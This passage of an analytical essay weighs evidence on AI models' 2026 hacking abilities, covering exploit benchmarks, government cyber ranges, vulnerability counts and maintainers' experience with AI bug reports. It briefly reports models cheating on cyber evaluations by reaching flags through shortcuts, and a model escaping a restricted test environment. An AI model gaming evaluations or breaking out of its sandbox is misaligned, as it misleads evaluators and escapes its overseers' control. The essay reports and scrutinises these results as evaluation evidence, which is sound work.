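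This is a good check on fifteen documents. It does nothing for the thousands of other findings, and Anthropic chose which fifteen to include.

### The exploit tests of May and June

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that in April no public test of exploit-building was hard enough for Mythos Preview. By 22 May, university researchers had produced two that were hard enough, and Anthropic ran its models on both.

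Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, built ExploitBench from 41 flaws that Google had already fixed in V8, the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome and several other browsers. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix, and has to build an exploit that works with V8's own defences switched on. A program then checks the exploit against 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running any instructions the attacker chooses. Mythos Preview reached the last milestone on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached it under the same conditions, though one did so on two flaws with special tooling. Reaching it is roughly equivalent to taking over a browser tab, which is serious but does not give the attacker control of the computer.

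Because these flaws were public, the model could have remembered some of the answers, but one case suggests that it did not always need to. For a flaw whose public exploits worked only some of the time, Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Lee had once discussed the same plan with the author of an earlier exploit, but they dropped it as too complicated. Lee knew of no published information on the technique.

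The University of California, Berkeley, and several partners built the other test, ExploitGym, from 898 patched flaws in V8, Linux and other open-source projects. Given two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157, against 15 for Opus 4.6, a striking tenfold improvement in a few months. The totals rise to 226 and 36 when they include exploits that used a different flaw in the same program. Mythos Preview still failed on more than four-fifths of the intended flaws, and the researchers had turned off the usual defences.

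Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, using a benchmark that Anthropic had helped create. They chose 12 contracts whose flaws became public only after the models' training data ended. Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and stole $35 million in simulation, about $15 million more than the next-best model. The dollar figure is a weak measure of skill because, with so few contracts, it depends heavily on how much money one or two of them happened to hold.

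In June Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on flaws that had just become public. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the model could build working exploits for them in hours instead of weeks. This is a greater concern for Ruth's clinics than the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, because an attacker could be ready the same afternoon she publishes a patch.

The May tests partly answer the complaint that Anthropic chose its own tests. University researchers designed two of them, and Lee and Brumley checked Anthropic's ExploitBench results and transcripts. But Anthropic still ran its own models, and its staff contributed to ExploitGym. Outsiders have reached similar conclusions. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier ones, and Epoch AI, a research group that compared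 about fifteen benchmarks, found a major advance in exploit-building.

### Mythos 5 and its successors

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, which came out on 9 June, describes the model as "only modestly above" Mythos Preview at skills such as building exploits. Mythos 5 reached 78% of the milestones on ExploitBench, compared with 69% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, includes several of the same tests. Both cards also give scores for the Opus models, which Anthropic sells more widely. Anthropic switched off the Mythos models' safeguards for the tests, so their scores show what they can do when no requests are blocked.

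| Model | Firefox: attempts ending in a working exploit | Open-source projects: entry points with any crash | Open-source projects: full takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 70.8% | 76.7% | 12 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.8% | 61.5% | 0 |
| Mythos 5 | 88.4% | 80.0% | 13 |
| Opus 5 | 52.4% | 79.4% | 4 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 98.0% | 78.7% | 17 |

The open-source columns are not comparable with the April results because Anthropic had cut the test from about 7,000 entry points to about 830, all of which already had a known input that caused a crash. That explains how the crash rate could be so high.

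Four of the five models find crashes at nearly the same rate and differ mainly in what they can do after finding one. The scores for finding flaws may have reached the limit of what this test can measure. The Firefox test is also near its limit, since Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. Some of its improvement on that test could be recall, which was an earlier concern too. Mythos 5.1 learned from text up to June 2026, and by then Mozilla had fixed the Firefox flaws and Anthropic had written about them.

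Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable 5.2 is the same model with stronger safeguards, for general sale. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a newer cybersecurity test, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, and 89.6% on another, CVE Rediscovery, up from 78.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Opus 5.5, tested without its safeguards, also beat Mythos 5.1 on both. By the autumn, therefore, safeguards accounted for much of the difference between the models Anthropic sold to everyone and those it reserved for approved customers.

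Anthropic's formal assessment of these models is milder than Amodei's language. Its risk framework has two levels for cyberattacks. At the lower level, a model gives real technical help with known methods but still needs people to complete a large operation. At the upper level, it can run whole operations alone and invent new methods of attack. Anthropic put both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 at the lower level, though it said in September that Mythos 5.1 was getting closer to the upper one. Amodei's warning that month about a swarm taking over the internet concerned future models, so it is consistent with these ratings, but the tests do not show that any Mythos model up to that point could do this.

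### Where the skill came from

Carlini and colleagues say Mythos Preview's cybersecurity skill came from general training. If so, Amodei's forecast that others would soon catch up is more plausible, because rivals would not have to repeat some special effort.

Anthropic says it did not "explicitly train" the model for these abilities, but that doesn't rule out relevant practice during training, and only Anthropic knows what the training included. A company teaching a model to write and repair code presumably gives it many bugs to fix, including some security flaws. Anthropic was more cautious in July about Opus 5, another general-purpose model, writing that any such skill "likely reflects general capability gains".

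The results for Opus 5 complicate the explanation. Opus 5 found flaws in the open-source projects about as often as Mythos 5 did, but produced 4 full takeovers to Mythos 5's 13. If both skills come from general ability, models do not gain them at the same time. Building an exploit may require more ability, because the model has to get a long series of steps right and a single error ruins the result. That would fit the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. It would also mean that a rival could match Mythos Preview at finding flaws well before matching it at exploiting them.

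## Tests by outside evaluators

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, tested an early version of Mythos Preview and published its results in April 2026. It had been testing models from several companies since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's models and Anthropic's earlier ones.

### Puzzles and simulated networks

One of AISI's two kinds of test is the capture-the-flag puzzle. The evaluators hide a short piece of secret text, the "flag", in a system with a weakness. The model can get the flag only by finding and exploiting the weakness, so marking is easy. AISI sorts its puzzles into four levels. The easiest suit people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest usually call for ten or more years' experience.

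No model could complete an expert puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at them. But expert puzzles are scarce. Only eight of the 70 puzzles that AISI used to compare models in July were expert puzzles, according to its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, so one or two results can change the score on them a good deal.

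Each puzzle tests one skill, but someone attacking a company has to get many steps right in sequence while moving from machine to machine. AISI built simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, to test this. Its main range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

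Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. The three successes account for most of that lead. If each counts as 32 steps, the seven failures averaged about 18, only slightly above Opus 4.6's average.

Mythos Preview failed on AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. The model got stuck among the network's ordinary computers and never reached the industrial equipment, so the failure shows little about whether it could attack a power station.

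In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of the model completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts per model, that difference could easily be luck. The Cooling Tower result is somewhat better evidence of a difference, because no other model had completed it.

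The ranges are easier than real networks. The attacker starts inside the network, there are no defenders or security tools, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. In May Amodei named schools, hospitals and banks as likely victims. These results support his claim more strongly for a small school with nobody watching its network than for a bank with a full-time security team.

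The test conditions may also have understated what the model can do. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached that limit. An attacker with more money could let it run longer. On the other hand, AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and a model that reaches a flag by a shortcut gets credit for a skill it may not have.

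### How fast the skill is growing

To measure progress over time, AISI estimates how long a human expert would need to solve each of its puzzles, then works out the puzzle length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. That length was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than even the faster trend predicted. Results from METR, a research non-profit that measures general software work in a similar way, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

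AISI's puzzles are too short to measure how far above the trend Mythos Preview is. Only six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per puzzle. Many of the human times are also uncertain, since AISI timed experts on just over a third of the puzzles and relied on estimates for the rest.

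Amodei told the Financial Times that he saw nothing slowing down in AI generally. AISI's figures support this for hacking skill up to the spring of 2026. But AISI warns that the curve is not a forecast, and it did not know whether the two newest models were the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

### Epoch AI's combined index

By June the sceptics had a good argument, because GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on many tests, and OpenAI had released it without a disaster. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence to see whether Anthropic had exaggerated.

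Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests into one index. Averaging the raw scores would be misleading, because some tests are much harder than others and few models have taken all of them. Epoch's method puts the tests and the models on a common scale, so a middling score on a hard test can count for more than a high score on an easy one. Epoch also adjusted for tests on which a perfect score is impossible. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch that only 60–70% of the vulnerabilities in their test could be fully exploited, so Epoch treated 65% as full marks.

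It then drew a straight line through the results of the leading models since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The lead is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

Anthropic also supplied much of the data. Epoch says a lot of the improvement comes from ExploitBench, ExploitGym, AISI's ranges and a smart contract test, and Anthropic ran its own model on all of these except AISI's ranges.

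Epoch found two reasons why people had disagreed about GPT-5.5. Some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview that was about as good as GPT-5.5, while Project Glasswing participants received a much stronger version on 7 April. AISI's results fit this explanation, since the first version it tested completed The Last Ones as often as GPT-5.5 did. Many of the tests were also too easy to distinguish the two models, and the gap appeared only on harder ones such as ExploitBench.

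Nearly all of these tests measure how well a model exploits flaws, and Epoch considered the evidence on that clear. It was much less sure about how well models find flaws. It knew of no public test of finding flaws in source code that was still hard enough for the best models, so it looked at how many serious flaws had come to light at companies using Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The number rose sharply in April and May, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the search. If someone paid for the first thorough search of Ruth's booking program, she would probably learn of new flaws even if the searchers used last year's model.

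XBOW, a security company that Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview, came closest to a fair comparison, which would give an old and a new model the same code and the same budget. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when it could also read the source code.

Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 was smaller. XBOW's chart shows that Mythos Preview found about 11 flaws for each one it missed (roughly 92% of them), and GPT-5.5 found about 7.5 (roughly 88%). XBOW also reported that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money, which supports Epoch's suspicion that spending accounts for part of the spring surge.

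XBOW also found that Mythos Preview, though very good at reading code, did worse without access to the running program than without the code. This matters for programs like Ruth's. Many flaws come from how a program is set up, or from how parts that are sound on their own work together, and reading the code alone may not reveal them.

Epoch thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is mostly that it reports fewer false ones and judges severity better. Its plausible explanation is that a model able to build an exploit can use it to check that a flaw is real. The maintainers of the file-transfer tool curl also remarked on how few false positives there were, even though their scan found only one minor flaw. Ruth, who wasted an evening on a false report, might value fewer false reports more than a longer list of possible flaws.

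### What small models found

Stanislav Fort had already made a stronger version of the sceptics' case in April. He is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, so he has a commercial interest in showing that customers don't need Mythos. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, he gave eight cheap models, most of them open-weight, code containing flaws that Anthropic had showcased.

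All eight models recognised the FreeBSD flaw that had let Mythos Preview take over a server. One of them cost 11 cents per million tokens, compared with the $25 Anthropic had announced for Mythos Preview. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder. Only one model explained it fully, and another explained part of it.

Fort had given the models a far easier task than Mythos Preview faced. He showed them the faulty piece of code with some background on it, and in the OpenBSD case his question hinted at the kind of mistake. He acknowledged that the results were therefore an upper limit on what the models would do by themselves. The core of FreeBSD has about 35,000 files, and someone searching it does not know which, if any, contains a flaw.

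False alarms make a search of that size even harder. If a model wrongly flagged 1% of those files, someone would have to check 350 false reports. A reader, Chase Brower, found that one of the models Fort had tested still reported a flaw in the FreeBSD code after the maintainers had fixed it. Fort then gave the fixed code to six models, three times each, and they raised false alarms in 12 of the 18 runs. Only one model was right every time on both the faulty and the fixed code, so an alarm from any of the others was weak evidence of a flaw.

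*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone companies pay to break into their systems), describes an experiment by the security company Semgrep. Semgrep told several models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to look for vulnerabilities in the right files but gave them no other hints. None of them found either flaw. Most still failed when Semgrep showed them which part of the file to read.

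AISLE answered part of this objection in *System Over Model*, where Fort describes a simple scanner that uses cheap models to check a project file by file. For each file, a model writes notes on what the code does, looks for flaws, and then reviews its own findings several times to weed out mistakes. Fort tried six models on the whole file that contained the FreeBSD flaw, again three times each. They found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs. When given the fixed version, they correctly did not report it in 17 of 18 runs.

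He then ran the scanner over the entire core of FreeBSD, which took ten hours. It produced hundreds of possible flaws, and AISLE reviewed the 30 to 40 that looked most promising. Some were real, including one that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed and a 26-year-old memory error whose seriousness FreeBSD's security team was still assessing. Running the models cost less than $100 for the whole project, including a scan of OpenBSD but excluding the work of reviewing the results.

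This is a good reply when it comes to simple flaws. Semgrep's models failed on the same FreeBSD file with a general instruction, while AISLE's, some of them much cheaper, usually succeeded with detailed instructions and repeated checks. It seems that careful engineering can sometimes make up for a weaker model. But Fort does not report that the scanner found the OpenBSD flaw, and he expects it to miss many of the subtler flaws that AISLE's full system has found. That system is a more serious rival to Mythos Preview. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts three public FreeBSD CVE records each for AISLE and Anthropic.

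None of AISLE's small models built a working exploit. Fort asked them to reason about how one might work, and he accepts that building one may require a model like Mythos Preview. His evidence agrees quite well with Epoch's. If both are right, withholding Mythos Preview did more to keep criminals from building exploits than from finding flaws. Defenders could begin searching their own code with models that were already publicly available.

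### Newer models and real systems

In July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a joint assessment of a Chinese model that included results for the leading American models. CAISI (2026) reports that the most capable American models averaged 28.5 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones. By then, four publicly released closed models had completed that range, and the best two succeeded in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. On ExploitBench, the leading models built complete exploits for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

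The evaluators did not name the American models, so the results can't be used to rank Mythos 5 against its rivals. They also switched off the models' safeguards, which the public cannot ordinarily do. By late November, AISI's list of publications included work on how Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra behave, but no separate report on how well either can hack.

The best independent evidence on newer models comes from Irregular, a security company that tests models in cooperation with their developers. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains that the company wanted a new test because searching for unknown flaws makes it hard to compare models fairly. Such searches keep a model from relying on memory, but the results depend on luck and on which software the testers choose.

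FrontierCyber gives every model the same real product, such as an up-to-date phone or a widely used database, and the same goal, such as reading a protected file. Irregular hides a flag that the model can reach only by achieving the goal. It does not plant any flaws or suggest where to look.

GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 such challenges, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. While working on them, GPT-6 Astra found several zero-days, including one in a popular database that would let an attacker run commands on the server. It also built an exploit for a common browser's JavaScript engine, but Irregular had turned off the browser's sandbox, as Anthropic had in its Firefox test.

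Neither model solved any of the challenges that Irregular had rated "elite", and GPT-6 Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The lower ratings are less informative because they were evidently rough predictions of difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "hard" challenges but only 30% of the "medium" ones.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes an earlier test in which the model had to escape from a restricted environment. The model found a fix that the software's developers had added to their public code 55 minutes before the test began, and guessed that the installed version still had the flaw. It escaped within five hours of the fix appearing. Users did not get the repaired version until four days later, so a clinic using that software would have been exposed even if it installed every update as soon as it came out.

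Irregular's other main test, CyScenarioBench, requires a model to carry out a long attack from beginning to end. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used it, and Irregular confirmed to Epoch in June that scores from different developers were comparable.

| Model | Average success on CyScenarioBench | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | Irregular |
| Mythos Preview | 29.2% | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5 | 36.7% | Anthropic |
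| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | Irregular |
| Mythos 5.1 | 61.7% | Anthropic |
| Mythos 5.2 | 76.3% | Anthropic |

Small differences in the table mean little, because Irregular used eleven scenarios in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol and ten in its report on GPT-6 Astra. But the best score rose from under 30% to over 76% between April and November, a far larger change than the gaps of two or three points between rivals. GPT-6 Astra scored about twice as high as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release in April.

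## Flaws found and fixed in real software

Amodei's claim that Mythos Preview finds serious unknown flaws depends most on the judgment of the people who have to fix them. By November 2026, many of these people had given their judgment. Some worked at companies that searched their own code through Project Glasswing, and others worked on open-source projects that received reports from Anthropic.

### What the Glasswing partners found

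On 22 May Anthropic announced that its roughly 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, the top two of four levels. Most partners had found hundreds each, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Anthropic withheld nearly all the details because attackers could have used them against anyone who had not yet updated. Outsiders therefore don't know who rated the flaws or how many the partners had fixed.

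Mozilla's result is easier to assess because Mozilla fixed everything it counted. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. The higher number is more impressive because Mozilla had already removed the flaws that the older model found, though it may also have searched harder the second time. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, though it found no entirely new class of flaw.

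Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large number of websites, found about 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, of which only 400 were of high or critical severity. Its staff thought the false positive rate was lower than that of human testers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, credited Mythos Preview and OpenAI's models with doing the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks.

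Public records also show a surge. Epoch AI found that high and critical CVE records at 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Records appear some time after discovery, so a few of the April ones presumably concern flaws found before the launch, and some of the flaws the partners found in May would not appear until later.

More spending could explain part of the surge. Anthropic's free credits let a company search all of its code instead of just the riskiest parts, and OpenAI's defensive programme, Daybreak, added to the money available for searches.

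### curl, a hard test

The best-known disappointment came from curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet with more than twenty billion installations, including on phones, cars and televisions. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg (2026), signed a contract for access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation but never received it. Someone who had access scanned curl for him and sent the results on 6 May.

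Mythos flagged five vulnerabilities in curl as "confirmed". Stenberg and his colleagues spent several hours on them and confirmed one, which they rated low severity. Three were false positives, because curl's documentation already described the behaviour, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The scan also found about twenty other ordinary bugs, nearly all of them real. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos had been "primarily marketing", but added that this was only one codebase and that the model might do better elsewhere.

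Few programs have had as much scrutiny as curl. Its developers had fuzzed it for years, and it had been through several outside audits. In the eight to ten months before the Mythos scan, other AI tools had led to between two and three hundred bug fixes, including probably a dozen or more published vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview could find only what all of these had missed. Its one low-severity finding could therefore mean either that it was no better than earlier tools or that there was little left to find. Flaws would be far easier to find in a first search of Ruth's booking program.

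The May scan evidently missed flaws in curl that others could find. AISLE (2026), the security company whose founder tested small models on Anthropic's showcase flaws, reports that curl's next release, on 24 June, covered 18 vulnerabilities, a record for the project, and that AISLE had found six of them. Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026) reports that by October the company's tools had led to 35 published curl vulnerabilities in about a year, more than any other group or person had ever found. But AISLE's engineers had put in a great deal of time, while the Mythos result came from one initial scan, and Stenberg did not know what it had cost. The result is therefore weak evidence about what the model could do with a longer search.

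In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used a new tool called OSS Scanner to find a curl flaw that Stenberg called one of the worst in a long time. His team rated its severity high, a level it had given to only two other flaws since 2021. They confirmed the flaw within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks, to 14 October, to fix it. Stenberg thought a successful attack was unlikely. Even so, the single low-severity finding from May is an incomplete measure of what Anthropic can find in curl.

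OSS Scanner sends its reports straight to the projects that sign up for it, without human review. Curl signed up in late October, and on 5 November it received 45 alleged vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

- 5 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity;
- 36 were real bugs with no security importance;
- 3 were not bugs at all;
- 1 was completely wrong, and the change it recommended would have created the very vulnerability it warned about.

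Of the 45 reports, 41 identified something worth fixing, but only 11% identified a vulnerability. Stenberg considered the reports high quality but "way too eager" to call things vulnerabilities. The rate was low partly because curl had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. The scanner rated 44 of the reports low severity and one medium.

### Anthropic's public count

The partners' results are mostly private, but Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software. An accompanying ledger lists each flaw that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. As of 21 November, the latest figures were for 2 November.

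Claude had produced 37,966 candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities, counted before anyone has checked them. Six outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them, or about 17%, and judged 6,009 to be valid. Maintainers in 680 projects had received 5,087 reports, replied to 3,635 and patched 629 of the flaws.

In those figures, the flaws that outside firms checked and the flaws that Anthropic reported overlap only partly. Outside firms had checked only 1,862 of the 5,087 reports. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, in some cases because maintainers had asked for everything it had. It had also not yet reported many of the flaws that the firms had confirmed, which it attributes to limited capacity.

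The dashboard's totals also include findings by later Mythos models and other Claude models, and Anthropic does not divide them by model. They cover findings since November 2025, five months before Mythos Preview was announced.

The firms' 94% rate of valid findings covers only the findings they reviewed, and it includes real bugs that somebody had already reported or that the maintainer probably won't fix. The rate for the unreviewed findings could be much lower, as curl's experience with its 45 reports suggests. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure, though a slow one.

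Some of the confirmed flaws were serious. One was in wolfSSL, an encryption library used in billions of devices, and would have let an attacker forge the certificates that browsers use to tell a real website from a fake one. A customer visiting a fake copy of their bank's site would have seen nothing wrong. The maintainers have since patched the flaw.

Comparing the November figures with those of 22 May can show whether repairs are keeping up. Alan Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures to a security mailing list on 23 May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The May candidate total and number of unreviewed reports come from Garrity's June review of the ledger.

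| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported without outside review | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the number without a patch tripled. Between the two dates, the number of flaws Anthropic had reported rose by 3,491 and the number of patches rose by 532, or about one patch for every six or seven reports. Some reports were only days old on 2 November, so the final patched share should be higher than 12%.

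Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws in that group, about 60% of the group would still have been unpatched more than five months later. The true proportion could be somewhat lower, because Anthropic has since withdrawn some reports and merged others, but how recently the reports went out still can't explain most of the delay.

### How serious the flaws were

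At launch, Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, assuming that the model's severity ratings would hold up. By May, Anthropic had a much larger sample. It reported that the model had rated 6,202 open-source findings high or critical and that reviewers, mostly at the outside firms, had checked 1,752 of them. The reviewers found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) deserved a high or critical rating. If the rest were similar, there would be nearly 3,900 serious flaws in total, so "thousands" was still a fair description, although more than a third of the checked findings did not deserve the model's rating.

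Maintainers rated the findings as less severe than Claude did. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has reviewed the ledger several times. In September, Garrity (2026) compared the severity ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

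Anthropic explains that many projects have their own rules for rating severity, which Claude cannot see, so one maintainer may call a flaw critical and another may call it low. That is plausible, but a maintainer's rules usually reflect how people use the program, and a rating that ignores this is a poor guide to how much danger they are in. Maintainers may also have reasons to rate flaws low, since a high rating means urgent work and bad publicity. The 51.3% covers only flaws that maintainers had rated, usually in a published advisory, and the rest may differ.

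The dashboard also compares severity ratings for 1,868 findings. The outside firms gave exactly the same rating as Claude 88% of the time and upheld about 96% of its high and critical ratings. These results are much more favorable to Claude than the 62% from May, probably because the comparison covers only findings that made it into the ledger. Anthropic gives priority to reporting high and critical findings, so those the firms had downgraded were less likely to be included. The May figure is the better guide to how often the model's serious ratings are right.

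### VulnCheck's doubts about the ledger

Garrity's other main complaint is that the ledger shows far fewer fixes than the dashboard's headline. In June, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) counted 27 fixed findings when Anthropic was citing 88 published advisories. In September, the ledger listed 202 fixed findings and the headline figure was 421. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), published in Infosecurity Magazine, reports Garrity's latest count of 217 fixed, 4,866 reported to maintainers and 193 that Anthropic had yet to report. The remaining ledger entries were 1,654 duplicates and 419 that Anthropic had withdrawn. Anthropic had not answered the magazine's questions by publication.

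The two totals measure different things. The headline figure of 629 includes every flaw patched after Anthropic reported it, whether or not the maintainer replied. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German check of VulnCheck's figures against the dashboard, found that 217 of the 629 were marked "fixed" in the ledger. Anthropic publishes the details of a flaw only when its disclosure period ends, normally about 45 days after a patch, so the ledger is likely to lag behind.

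Garrity is right that the records don't fully match, though, because a 45-day wait doesn't explain the whole gap. Anthropic's headline count was already 421 patches when Garrity looked in early September, and 45 days from then is late October. The ledger should therefore have listed roughly 400 fixed flaws by 2 November, unless Anthropic had extended many of the deadlines.

He is less persuasive about the pace of repair. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic recorded only 15 more fixes between September and November while adding nearly 12,000 findings. Over the same period, the headline number of patches rose by 208. Both figures come from Anthropic, but the larger better reflects what maintainers did, because the smaller also depends on when Anthropic updates its ledger.

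VulnCheck also divides the 217 fixes by all 37,966 candidates, which gives about 0.6%. But maintainers had never heard of most of those candidates, so they could not have fixed them. Dividing by the 5,087 reports is fairer and gives about 4%, even with the lower count of fixes.

In its ledger, Anthropic uses "duplicate" for a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own findings. It lists flaws that were already known elsewhere as withdrawn. Garrity takes the jump in duplicates from two in September to more than 1,600 in November as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic waits to report them, but the increase doesn't show that.

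Anthropic's figures suggest that it was sending maintainers the same bug more than once. In October, according to Poireault, the company said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to maintainers. By 2 November, after it had removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings from its totals, the figure was 3,225. If most of the difference was duplicates, about a third of those reports were repeats, and maintainers like Ruth had to read them to find that out. The 37,966 candidates therefore probably include many repeats too.

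VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and stands to gain from showing that a rival source is unreliable, as KIberblick notes. Most of VulnCheck's numbers are still correct, and it counts some things that Anthropic doesn't. Garrity has traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic, while the dashboard lists 230. Even 442 is only about 0.5% of the CVE records published in 2026 up to early November. But neither the ledger nor Garrity's list includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own code and fix without crediting Anthropic.

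### Schneier's criticism

In June, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was asking for trust. He accepted that Mythos was finding many vulnerabilities, some dangerous, but could not understand why maintainers had patched almost none of them. He found "something fishy about the data" and considered Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. He also called Project Glasswing a fantastic PR move and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

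In the May update that Schneier was discussing, Anthropic said that maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws it had reported, and it gave three reasons why there weren't more. Most of the unpatched flaws were still within the usual 90-day limit. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it, so the count was probably too low. Anthropic also admitted that its reports were adding to the work of people who already had too much to do. It said it was withholding details to protect users of unpatched software.

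The first reason was valid in June but no longer applied to those reports by late August. The third has the most support, since maintainers say the same. Withholding details of unpatched flaws is normal, and publishing them to satisfy Schneier would have put users at risk. But withholding them leaves outsiders unable to check most of the findings, and slow repairs prolong this.

Schneier's post gave no evidence for his claim that Mythos was no better at finding flaws. XBOW's comparison is evidence against the claim for Opus 4.6, but the claim is more plausible for GPT-5.5, which came close to Mythos Preview in that test.

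### Why fixing became the bottleneck

A model can now find a flaw in a few hours, but people still do nearly all the work that follows. Before sending a reviewed report, Anthropic or one of its six firms has to reproduce the problem, reassess its severity, check whether a fix already exists and write an explanation for the maintainer. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* that it had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had managed to review about 6,000.

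According to Anthropic, high or critical flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. A maintainer who received ten such reports on the same day and patched them one after another at that rate would finish after twenty weeks, well past both a 90-day deadline and the 30 days that Anthropic will allow for serious flaws from January 2027. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

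Better reports have not reduced maintainers' workload. Stenberg says that the made-up AI reports that used to plague curl had practically disappeared by the spring of 2026, and that his team now faces "high volume, high quality". A maintainer can dismiss a nonsensical report in minutes, but a correct one requires a decision and usually a repair, even if no user would ever have encountered the bug. The curl team refused all vulnerability reports throughout July to rest and catch up on other work.

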